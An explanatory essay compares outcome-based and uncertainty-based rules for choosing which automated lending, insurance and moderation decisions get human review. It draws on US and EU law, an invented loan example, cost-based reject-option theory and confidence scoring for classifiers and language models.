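# Choosing which AI outputs get human review: by type of outcome or by model uncertainty

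## What a review rule decides

Many organisations use software to make decisions their staff once made, such as whether to approve a loan, keep a post on a social network or grant a benefit. In human review, a person checks some of these decisions and can change them. Software usually makes far more decisions than people can check, so the organisation needs a review rule to determine which outputs a person sees.

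The volumes can be very large. According to the trade publication Social Media Today, TikTok's EU disclosures for the first half of 2026 show that it removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review. The company had 3,738 moderators for the region. To check every removal, each would have had to review nearly 28,000 in six months, not counting videos the software had left up. In lending, Upstart, a US company that provides AI models to banks and credit unions, says more than 90% of its loans are fully automated.

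Outcome-based review sends outputs to a person according to what the system decided. It normally targets adverse decisions, which deny, remove or reduce something for the person concerned. For example, a bank might have its staff check every loan denial. In some settings, the law encourages organisations to review outputs this way. Uncertainty-based review sends outputs to a person when the model's confidence in them is low, whether the answer was yes or no. In learned deferral, developers train a system to predict when a person would do better than the model, and the system hands over those cases.

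### From score to decision

An automated loan decision starts with data about the applicant, such as income, debts and past repayments. A statistical model turns the data into a score, often the estimated probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). The lender sets a decision threshold in advance, which is the score at which the system switches between approving and rejecting. With a threshold of 20%, the system approves an applicant who scores 12% and rejects one who scores 35%.

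The organisation chooses what decision follows from a model's score. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), which the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) wrote for its bank inspectors, describes many ways to compress an applicant's data into a score, and leaves each bank to choose when and where to use scores in its lending process. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a similar separation, in which one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and separate enforcement software then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer.

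A lender can change the threshold without changing the model. Lowering it from 20% to 15% turns away more people, some of whom would have repaid, while raising it approves more people who will default. Unless the scores perfectly separate borrowers who will repay from those who will default, no threshold avoids both errors.

Some automated refusals involve no judgement of this sort. A payment system that rejects a certain type of card is applying a rule that a person set in advance, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, does not count that as a decision by the system. Its March 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, contrasts this with a lettings platform whose software uses a person's letting history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour to decide whether to allow the lease. Review rules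 matter for systems like the lettings platform, where the software evaluates people and can be wrong.

### Two errors and three measures

Meta illustrates both kinds of error with a misleading headline about public health. A screenshot of the headline that includes the computer's menu bar makes the same false claim, and software that fails to recognise it leaves a violation online. If someone changes two words so that the headline becomes accurate, software that removes it for looking nearly identical has taken down a legitimate post.

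| Term | Meaning | Example from a loan | Example from a post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful denial | An adverse decision that should have been favourable; in content moderation, a wrongful removal | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid | The platform deletes a post that breaks no rule |
| Wrongful approval | A favourable decision that should have been adverse; in content moderation, a missed violation | The lender accepts someone who then defaults | A post that incites violence stays up |
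| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted thing happens | Of 100 applicants with a score of 30%, about 30 default | Of 100 posts with a score of 95% for hate speech, about 95 are hate speech |
| Confidence | How sure the model is of its output, usually as a probability | A default risk of 2% means 98% confidence in repayment | A score of 55% for hate speech is little better than a coin toss |
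| Review budget | The number or share of outputs that people have time to check | Staff can reread 50 applications a day | Moderators can check one removal in a hundred |

"Wrongful" here refers to how things would have turned out. A lender can follow its own policy and the law and still wrongfully refuse someone who would have paid every instalment.

Calibration concerns groups of cases. A lender with calibrated scores knows that about 30 of 100 applicants with a 30% predicted risk of default will default, but not which 30. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) assumes in its analysis of review budgets that scores are perfectly calibrated and that reviewers never make mistakes. The second assumption is less plausible for loan officers than for content moderators, because a moderator can check a post against written rules,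 while a loan officer has to predict whether an applicant will default.

"Confidence" in the table is ambiguous, because a model can be fairly sure of its prediction even when the decision is close. For example, a model might give an applicant a 21% risk of default, and so a 79% chance of repayment. A lender that refuses loans above a 20% risk would turn the applicant down, but a slightly different income figure would have reversed the result. "The model is unsure" can therefore mean that the score is near 50% or that it is near the decision threshold. The two meanings coincide when the threshold is 50%, but lenders have little reason to set it there.

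### Before the decision, after it, or on appeal

A person can review a case before the decision takes effect. Meta's *How technology detects violations* says that the company removes most violating posts automatically but sends some suspected violations to review teams, who check them before acting. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers this the stage at which oversight can matter most, because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. But review delays the decision, so an applicant waits longer for the money, and a violent video may spread while it sits in the queue.

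Review can also come after the decision has taken effect, typically on a sample of cases. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) accepts sampling as a practical way to handle high volumes but sets out its limits. By the time a reviewer finds the error, the person may already have been harmed, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn that anything went wrong. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but a later correction may not help much if someone has already lost a flat because their loan was refused.

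The third possibility is review on appeal, when the affected person asks for it. In the ICO's example, a bank's software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and nobody looks at the case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, part of the same draft guidance, uses "human involvement" for a person's role while the decision is being made and "human intervention" for a review that someone requests afterwards. Spot checks count as neither, because they leave some decisions with no human involvement and the affected person did not ask for the checks.

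In an appeals system, the people affected choose which cases are reviewed, rather than the organisation. They mostly contest decisions that hurt them, such as a refused loan, so appeals work rather like outcome-based review. Content moderation is a partial exception, because a post can harm people other than its author. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, accepts complaints about posts that a platform has left up as well as posts it has removed (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

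Appeals can uncover errors on a large scale. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own channels under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. This figure does not estimate the overall error rate, because users choose what to appeal and presumably favour decisions that look mistaken to them. The error rate among decisions they do not appeal could be much lower, though it could also be high in places where people do not know they can appeal.

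### What each rule needs in order to work

Outcome-based review uses only the system's decision, so a bank can apply it to a system with badly calibrated confidence scores or to a vendor's system that reports no scores.

Uncertainty-based review needs a usable score and a way to hand cases to a person. Muric and Minton describe the usual design, which uses two thresholds instead of one. A platform might leave up posts that score below 30% for hate speech, remove those above 70%, and send the rest to moderators. The review budget limits how wide the middle band can be, and if wrongly removing a post is as bad as wrongly leaving one up, the band should be centered around 50%. The EDPS points out that a system with no mechanism for handing over a case may register high uncertainty and continue anyway. It gives the example of a benefits system, which should alert a member of staff when a claimant's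 income records conflict with the declared income, and transfer the case if necessary.

Learned deferral also needs an estimate of how well the person would do. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) states the ideal rule, which is to hand over a case when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If a model is 70% sure of an answer and the loan officer gets such cases right 60% of the time, the model keeps the case despite its modest confidence. If the model is 90% sure but the officer knows the local employers and is right 95% of the time, the case goes to the officer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) deals with systems that abstain based on their own confidence, and distinguishes them from learned deferral, which usually includes an explicit model of the human expert's performance.

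### Outcome, stakes and risk score

When an organisation promises that people will review its "high-risk" decisions, it hasn't specified which decisions those are. It may mean decisions with a particular outcome, such as all denied applications. It may mean decisions on a particular subject or with high stakes, such as all mortgages, whether approved or denied, because someone's home depends on them. The ICO similarly points organisations to effects on finances, jobs, health, education and housing when it explains how to recognise a significant decision. Or the organisation may mean decisions with a high risk score, and review the applicants with the highest predicted chance of default. A request for a tiny overdraft from someone almost certain to default has a high score but low stakes, while a large mortgage for a very safe borrower has a low score but high stakes.

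Meta chooses posts for human review using both stakes and a model's score. It ranks them by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading, and how likely they are to break the rules. The first two factors measure stakes, and the third is the model's score. A queue sorted by likelihood alone would start with the posts the model is most certain break the rules, which uncertainty-based review would skip. Before Meta adopted this ranking, its reviewers spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, and Meta says many of those were minor or clearly within the rules.

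Organisations combine these criteria. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes handing more enforcement to AI while people keep the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. This rule selects cases by outcome (the account is disabled), by stakes (a whole account rather than one post) and by user request (the appeal).

### An invented example: 10,000 loan applications

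A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 applications and denies those with a default risk above 20%. Its staff can review 2,500 cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, the applicants fall into four groups, and everyone in a group has the same score.

| Group | Applications | Default risk | Decision | Expected errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5,000 | 2% | Approved | 100 wrongful approvals |
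| B | 2,500 | 10% | Approved | 250 wrongful approvals |
| C | 1,500 | 30% | Denied | 1,050 wrongful denials |
| D | 1,000 | 80% | Denied | 200 wrongful denials |

If the scores are calibrated, each figure in the last column is the group's size multiplied by its error rate. In group A, 2% of 5,000 borrowers default, which makes 100 wrongful approvals. In group C, 70% of the 1,500 people refused would have repaid, which makes 1,050 wrongful denials. Across all groups, the lender can expect 350 wrongful approvals and 1,250 wrongful denials, so half of its 2,500 denials are wrongful. The model and the threshold can still be sound, since a default may cost the lender much more than a good loan earns.

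Outcome-based review of denials covers groups C and D, which together use exactly the whole budget. A reviewer who made no mistakes would find all 1,250 wrongful denials but none of the 350 wrongful approvals, because the reviewer would never see a file from group A or B.

If staff could review only 1,000 cases, the choice between selecting by outcome and selecting by risk score would start to matter. If they took the highest scores first, they would read all of group D, which contains 200 wrongful denials. If they instead drew 1,000 denials at random from C and D, they could expect to see 500 wrongful ones.

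Which groups uncertainty-based review covers depends on how uncertainty is measured. If it is measured by closeness to 50%, group C's scores are the least certain, followed by group D's, so a lender with a budget of 2,500 reviews would review the same files as under outcome-based review. If it is measured by closeness to the 20% threshold, groups B and C tie as the least certain, each ten percentage points away. Together they contain 4,000 applications, some of them approvals, which is more than the lender can review, so no files from group D are reviewed.

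## The case for reviewing adverse decisions

Supporters of outcome-based review first consider who is harmed by a mistake. The invented lender wrongly accepts 350 people and wrongly refuses 1,250. It can spread its losses on the 350 bad loans across thousands of good ones, and it sets its interest rates to allow for some defaults. Each person wrongly refused bears the harm alone, and some may lose a house they had agreed to buy or go without a car they need for work.

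The lender is also much more likely to discover a mistaken approval than a wrongful denial. A default shows up in its accounts, but the lender never sees whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Supporters would therefore spend the review budget on the errors that the organisation is least likely to find by itself.

### The right to be heard

Much of the argument comes from the law on how public authorities treat individuals. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments, because someone cut off by mistake might have nothing to live on while disputing the decision. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely, and requires the administration to give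 reasons for its decisions. In both cases the right to be heard depends on the outcome, so officials who grant a benefit owe the recipient no hearing.

A hearing can bring out facts that the software never had. Someone refused a loan may know that the unpaid debt on their file belongs to a person with the same name, or that they missed two payments while in hospital. Giving reasons helps even when the refusal is correct, because the applicant can then decide whether to pay off a card, apply elsewhere or give up. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that government automation erodes these protections. If a programmer misreads a policy, the software can apply the mistake to thousands of people without proper notice or a chance to object.

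This argument does not depend on how many errors review would find. In the invented example, 70% of the denials in group C and 20% of those in group D are wrongful. A manager who wants to correct as many mistakes as possible would start with group C. But if people are entitled to a hearing when they are denied, applicants in both groups have an equal claim to one.

It is less clear that a private company owes anyone a hearing. *Goldberg* and Article 41 bind public bodies, while a bank is mostly free to choose its customers. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant can get the specific reasons, but the lender need not have a person reconsider the decision. Those who would require human reconsideration argue that a home, a job or credit can matter as much as a welfare payment, and that a refused applicant may have nowhere else to go if other companies use the same score.

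The right has limits even against the state. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed officials to stop disability payments before a full hearing, as long as one was available afterwards. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of extra procedure and the burden on the government. Applying the right to automated decisions requires a similar weighing, because a hearing for every refused applicant takes staff time.

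### A rule that outsiders can check

Outcome-based review is also easier for regulators to audit. An inspector can ask a bank for its list of denials and a record of who reviewed each one, and any denial without a record is a breach. To audit uncertainty-based review, the inspector would need the model's scores, the range of scores that leads to review, and evidence that the scores are calibrated. The bank could also narrow that range to review fewer cases, and no applicant would notice, because applicants know when they have been refused but not how confident the model was.

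Reviewing every adverse decision also covers cases where the model is confident but wrong. Suppose a clerk types an applicant's income as £6,000 instead of £60,000. The model may then predict a default with high confidence, and a rule that selects only low-confidence predictions would skip the file. If every denial is reviewed, a person will see the file, although they still have to notice the missing zero.

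### Colorado's right to review

Colorado has made the type of outcome part of its law on automated decisions. The Senate passed the act by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act replaces a 2024 law on AI and discrimination and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

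The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines an adverse outcome in two parts. The first covers decisions that deny, end, revoke or materially reduce someone's access to an opportunity or service. The second covers materially worse prices or terms, if they are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access compared with what similar consumers get. Approving a loan at a rate the applicant cannot pay could therefore be an adverse outcome.

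The right has two further conditions. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services, and software must have "materially influenced" it, meaning that the software's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the result. The act therefore selects decisions by both outcome and stakes, and it covers decisions that a person made using a software score as well as fully automated ones.

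After an adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to describe the decision, the software's role in it, and the consumer's rights. The consumer can then ask for the personal data behind the decision, correct factual errors in it, and request "meaningful human review". The right to correct does not cover scores or predictions, so an applicant can correct a wrong income figure but not a risk score.

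The act sets a fairly high standard for the review. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and the training to judge it. They must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, know the main factors behind the system's output, and not default to that output. Finding out whether reviewers meet this standard in practice requires empirical study.

#### Limits on the right

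A company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that the act does not define. The attorney general's rules provide some guidance. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the adopted version sets out when companies can decline a request for review. The first draft, from August, listed factors for judging commercial reasonableness and presumed in favour of review in some cases, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The securities industry's trade association, SIFMA (2026), objected that one such presumption, for decisions about a "basic human need", might extend to lending. It asked the attorney general to limit the phrase to food, shelter, clothing and medical care. Whether a refused borrower gets a review could depend on definitions like this one.

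The industry group SIFMA also wanted the rules to leave out the servicing and collection of existing debts, but PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules expressly include both. In its August draft, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) gave the example of a bank that sends a customer's overdue card debt to collections because software inferred from their location, credit score and payment history that they were unlikely to pay. The decision is adverse even though the customer has not applied for anything.

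The act also has large exemptions. It does not treat content moderation, advertising or fraud prevention as consequential decisions. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant, and most of the act does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except in employment. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and it gives consumers no new right to sue. Until 2030, a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

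#### The rules of November 2026

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026) quotes their main provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. A company must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it.

The rules also cover companies that say a person made the decision. If the company looked at a software-generated score or ranking of someone before or while deciding, that output is presumed to have influenced the outcome. In one example, a hiring manager reads work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that separate work, which a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot do.

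Business groups had attacked an earlier version of this presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the October draft confused correlation with causation, because its presumption applied when the decision matched the software's output. A careful reviewer who independently agreed with the software would trigger it, which might discourage companies from using reviewers. The objection has some force, since agreement alone does not distinguish careful work from rubber-stamping. But without any presumption, a company could escape the act by having someone glance at each score. The presumption also does limited damage to a company that cannot rebut it because, as Staney notes, it decides whether the act covers the tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

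Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final, and says a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has suspended their enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The National Law Review dates the order to 27 April 2026, before the new act passed, and considers many of xAI's claims moot now that the legislature has dropped the earlier law's duties on algorithmic discrimination.

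### Insurance denials that need a clinician

Some US states require a person to act before a health insurer denies coverage, even if no one requests it. Insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary and refuse to pay if not.

Texas's Senate Bill 815 (2025) bars the firms that make these judgements from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, wholly or partly. Under Arizona's House Bill 2175 (2025), a medical director must individually review a case before the insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. California's Senate Bill 1120 (2024) prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity, and leaves those decisions to physicians and other qualified professionals. The Texas and Arizona laws don't restrict approvals, so an insurer there can let software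 approve a scan in seconds.

There is good reason to treat approvals and denials of medical treatment differently. The patient's own doctor has usually requested the treatment, so an automatic approval follows the judgement of a clinician who has met the patient. An automatic denial overrules that clinician and saves the insurer money. Automatic loan approvals lack comparable support, because no independent expert has recommended the borrower.

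These laws apply to only part of the market. State insurance law generally does not govern health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work.

### What triggers review in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Lawyers often cite it as a right to have a person review a refusal, though its wording does not require a refusal. A company may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

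As worded, Article 22 covers automatic mortgage approvals as well as refusals, because it applies when a decision is fully automated and has a significant effect. In practice it works mostly for refusals, since the law's explanatory recitals give the refusal of an online credit application as an example and people who get what they wanted seldom contest it.

EU law once made the safeguards for automated contract decisions depend on the outcome. The 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, let a company automate such a decision if it granted the person's request. Otherwise, the company had to provide safeguards, such as a chance for the person to give their view. The GDPR dropped that distinction, but Germany kept a version of it for insurance. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act permits a fully automated decision under an insurance contract if the insurer grants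 the request.

Because Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, companies may be able to avoid it by involving a person in the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when companies may automate contract decisions, but the proposal also did not make human review depend on the outcome.

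Article 20 of the Digital Services Act comes closer to a right of appeal. All but small online platforms must let people complain free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision. The right covers removed posts, reduced visibility, suspended accounts and lost advertising income. It also covers decisions not to act, so someone who reported a threat can complain if the platform leaves it up. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means, but the article doesn't specify how much a person has to do on each one.

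A complaint from either side therefore triggers Article 20. Article 17 of the same law does depend on the outcome, because it requires platforms to give reasons to users whose content or accounts they restrict.

California's new privacy regulations also cover both outcomes. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's act, which takes effect on the same day. The California regulations apply to the "provision or denial" of a service, but only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. With some exceptions, a business must either let people opt out of the automated decision or let them appeal to a person who can overturn it.

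| Law | Does it cover favourable decisions? | When does a person get involved? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas and Arizona insurance laws | No | Before a denial for lack of medical necessity |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | No | After the consumer asks, if review is commercially reasonable |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if fully automated and significant | After the person asks, where a contract or consent permits automation |
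| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Yes, for example if someone reported a post that stayed up | After the user or the person who reported the content complains |
| California's privacy regulations | Yes, if software substantially replaces human judgement | After an appeal, or from the start if the person opts out |

### How many people ask

Reviewing every denial can create a much larger workload than reviewing denials only on request. US health insurance figures give a rough idea of the gap, although they include denials in which software played no part.

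The health policy organisation KFF, in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025), found that insurers selling through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied 19% of claims for care from providers in their networks. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of the denials, and insurers upheld 56% of those appealed, so appeals reversed fewer than one denial in 200.

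Patients appealed more often in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance programme for older people. KFF counted 3.2 million full or partial denials of requests for advance approval in the programme in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of them, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials they reconsidered. Appeals therefore changed nearly one in ten of all denials, and about 2.8 million went unchallenged.

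Like the rate for appeals against platforms, this reversal rate does not apply to decisions that nobody contested. Some appeals succeed because a doctor sends in a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. Still, insurers reversed denials on appeal so often that it is hard to believe the unchallenged ones contained no errors.

If applicants appealed at the Medicare Advantage rate, the hypothetical lender with 2,500 denials would review about 290 files. At the HealthCare.gov rate, it would review fewer than 25. Review on request takes much less work, but it leaves the selection to people who may be ill, short of time or unaware that they can appeal. Someone who has given up on a loan may also need help more than someone who knows how to contest a decision.

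Better notices could narrow the gap. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people invited to appeal also need to know why the company refused them, so that they can look for mistakes and object to something that could change the result. The August draft from the Colorado Attorney General partly met this need. Under the draft, companies could not give "internal standards or policies" as a reason for an adverse outcome, and they had to disclose any score that was a main reason, along with the personal data behind it.

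### When a favourable decision does the harm

A mistaken approval can harm the person who receives it, but outcome-based review rests on the assumption that people need protection mainly from refusals. A borrower who gets a loan they cannot repay may lose their savings and then their home. A patient whose insurer approves an unnecessary operation bears the risks of surgery. Such people have little reason to ask for a review at the time, and a rule that covers only denials would never send their cases to a reviewer.

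Other favourable errors harm third parties. If a platform wrongly leaves up a post with someone's home address and a call to attack them, the error suits the post's author but endangers the target. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets people who report content contest a decision to leave it up, but this doesn't help with posts that nobody reports.

Defenders of reviewing only adverse decisions can argue that other safeguards cover wrongful approvals. A lender loses money on a default, so it has its own reasons to look for bad loans, and in many countries the law requires it to check that borrowers can afford to repay. This argument is persuasive where the organisation bears the loss from its own error, but much weaker for a platform that leaves up a threat, because most of the harm falls on someone else. Reviewing only adverse decisions is therefore easier to defend in lending and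 insurance than in content moderation, where the same decision can be favourable to one user and adverse to another.

### Denials under another name

An operator that must review every denial has a reason to issue fewer of them. It could approve more people, which may or may not be welcome. It could also keep refusing people without recording the refusals as denials. A lender might leave an application pending, ask for one more document, or offer a loan at a rate the applicant is unlikely to accept. An employer might rank a candidate 80th for a job where only the top ten get interviews, without ever formally rejecting them. A platform might show a post to almost nobody instead of removing it.

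Legislators have anticipated several of these tactics. California's insurance law covers delays and modifications as well as denials, the Digital Services Act covers reduced visibility, and Colorado's definition includes terms that effectively deny access. The Colorado Attorney General's August draft applied this definition to a tenant who gets the apartment but must pay a $2,500 deposit, when others paid as little as $1,500 for a unit of the same size. Under the draft, a company that turns someone away because of an incomplete file would also have to say so and list the missing information, although it could refuse to accept that information until the person requested human review.

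Broader definitions make the rule harder to apply, which weakens one of the main arguments for it. Anyone can see whether a bank refused a loan. But to show that a loan's terms amounted to a refusal, a Colorado official needs to know what the bank offered similar customers and whether the difference was likely to keep this customer from getting the loan. The exemptions also give lenders room to relabel refusals. The act doesn't cover fraud prevention, so a lender that turns someone away at a fraud check may not owe them a review, even if they experience it as an ordinary refusal.

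Operators can also game uncertainty-based review, for instance by adjusting a model to output higher confidence scores. This is harder for outsiders to detect than a delayed decision. An applicant whose loan has been "pending" for three months knows that no money has arrived and can complain to a regulator.

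## The case for reviewing what the model is unsure of

Supporters of uncertainty-based review would send people the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong, whatever it decided, so that each hour of review corrects as many mistakes as possible. They think a bank that reviews every denial wastes reviewers' time, because it gives the same attention to denials that are almost certainly right as to those that are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

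Reviewing the answers a model is unsure of works only if errors cluster there, and they often do. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small language model answer 10,705 questions, nearly all about a passage supplied with the question. It got 19% wrong. They trained a very simple scorer to estimate from the language model's internal state whether each answer was right, and set a threshold so that 95% of the answers above it were correct. The 38% of answers below the threshold, which would go to a person, contained about five-sixths of the model's mistakes. Of those answers, 43% were wrong, so someone checking at random would have to review more than twice as many answers to find the same number of errors.

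Under this rule, reviewers can also catch errors in both directions. They see doubtful approvals as well as doubtful denials. On a social network, moderators see borderline posts that the software left up, even if nobody reported them.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose that an error in either direction costs 1, a review costs r, and the reviewer is always right. If the model has a probability e of being wrong about a case, accepting its decision costs e on average, while a review costs r. The organisation should therefore send the case for review when e is greater than r. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published on character recognition in the 1950s.

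With r = 0.1, a review lowers the expected cost when the model has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. For a yes-or-no decision where the model picks the likelier answer, that means reviewing any score between 10% and 90%. The system automatically approves an applicant with a 4% risk of default, because the expected cost of 0.04 is below the 0.1 cost of a review. At 35%, approval would cost 0.35 on average, so a person should review the application. At 97%, the system can refuse without a review. When the chance of error is exactly 10%, reviewing and not reviewing have the same expected cost, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) confirms that either is then optimal. If a review costs at least half as much as an error, it never lowers the expected cost, because a model that picks the likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

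The invented lender from earlier refused anyone with a default risk above 20%. If both errors cost the same, it should raise its threshold to 50% and approve group C.

| Group | Applications | Default risk | Decision | Chance of error | Expected errors | Review at r = 0.1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5,000 | 2% | Approved | 2% | 100 | No |
| B | 2,500 | 10% | Approved | 10% | 250 | Makes no difference |
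| C | 1,500 | 30% | Approved | 30% | 450 | Yes |
| D | 1,000 | 80% | Denied | 20% | 200 | Yes |

With no review, the lender makes 1,000 errors, at a cost of 1,000. Reviewing all 10,000 applications also costs 1,000. Reviewing groups C and D costs 250 and leaves 350 errors, for a total of 600. Reviewing only the denials, which are all in group D, costs 100 but leaves 800 errors, for a total of 900.

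The rule looks better here than it would in practice because we assumed that reviewers never make mistakes and that a default costs a lender the same as a lost customer, when it usually costs more. If the reviewer is wrong in 5% of cases, handing over a case costs r + 0.05, and the model should decide any case itself when its chance of error is below 15%.

Chow's rule only needs probability estimates accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the cutoff. With a review cost of 0.2, the cutoff is 80%, so an output skips review whether the model's probability is 88% or 96%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. But the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off, according to work by Fumera and colleagues cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010).

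Most organisations have a fixed review budget rather than a price per review, so they can rank cases by the chance of error and review them in that order until time runs out. The invented lender's staff would correct 30 errors per 100 files in group C, 20 in group D, 10 in group B and 2 in group A, so each extra reviewer corrects fewer errors than the last. A lender that stops at cases with a 20% chance of error is acting as if a review costs a fifth as much as a mistake. If it thinks reviews cost less than that, it should hire more reviewers.

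### The curve of errors against automation

An organisation can judge a confidence score by plotting the error rate among automated decisions against the share of cases it automates. It starts by automating every case, then gradually sends cases to human reviewers, beginning with the least confident. If the score is useful, the error rate falls as the automated share shrinks. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which describes software for spotting AI-written peer reviews, gives one point on such a curve. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the software classifies 79% of the peer reviews itself with 94.7% accuracy and leaves the rest to people.

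*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real curves with the best possible one, in which every correct output ranks above every wrong one. With that ranking, a model that is right 81% of the time, like the one Alves and Vermeersch tested, could automate 81% of its answers with no errors, or 85% while keeping 95% of the automated answers correct. The scorer trained on the model's internal state automated 62%, so it was useful but well short of the ideal.

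To choose a threshold, the organisation needs a sample of cases with known correct answers that developers did not use to train the model. It gives each case a confidence score, sorts the cases by score, and lowers the threshold as long as the cases above it meet the accuracy target. It should then test the threshold on further cases, because the choice may partly fit chance features of the sample. Alves and Vermeersch divided their data into ten parts, chose each threshold on nine and tested it on the tenth. Their best scorer met every target. With another scorer, a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy achieved only 94.2%, so the error rate was nearly twice what was intended.

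*RadAnnotate* (2026) used a simpler split for software that labels radiology reports. The researchers set thresholds on half of the data, and on the other half the system handled 140 of 255 reports without a person. At two minutes per report, this cut human work from 510 minutes to 230.

Small samples make thresholds unreliable. If 500 test cases are above the threshold and 95% of them are correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 93% to 97%. Halving that range takes about four times as many cases. Lenders can also use repayment records to check the accuracy of confident approvals, but not of confident denials.

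Keeping the evidence up to date also takes staff time. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), analysts check some of the automated decisions as well as the uncertain ones, and the system automates only where the checks provide enough evidence that automation is safe. On one dataset, people reviewed 27.0% of all cases when they checked 5% of the automated ones. Checking 10% lowered the total to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. Checking 30% raised the total to 37.6%.

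### Where confidence scores come from

Software that chooses from a fixed list, such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech", usually gives each option a probability, and the highest one can serve as a measure of its confidence. Using this class probability takes no extra computation, and Rabanser and Papernot note that more complex methods often perform no better.

Developers can also train several versions of a model from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Rabanser and Papernot compared four scores on an image-recognition task. Averaging the predictions of five networks brought the curve closest to the ideal, but this requires training and running five networks instead of one.

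Language models need other methods because they write free text. They produce it in small pieces called tokens, each with a probability. Multiplying these probabilities penalises long answers, so researchers often average them instead. The average still mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording, since "Paris" and "It is Paris" split the probability although they mean the same thing. The score also depends on which tokens are included. Alves and Vermeersch got a useful score from the tokens of the answer itself, but a much weaker one from the whole output, which included formatting and a longer explanation.

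In repeated sampling, software asks the model the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree. If nine out of ten are the same, the confidence is 90%. For longer answers, semantic entropy groups responses by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, and then measures how widely the responses spread across the groups, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains. Sampling works without access to the model's internals, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. A model can also repeat the same mistake ten times, so it helps to compare its answers with those of other models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding disagreement between models to repeated sampling generally worked better than sampling alone, but the combined measure can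 understate the uncertainty if the models learned from similar data.

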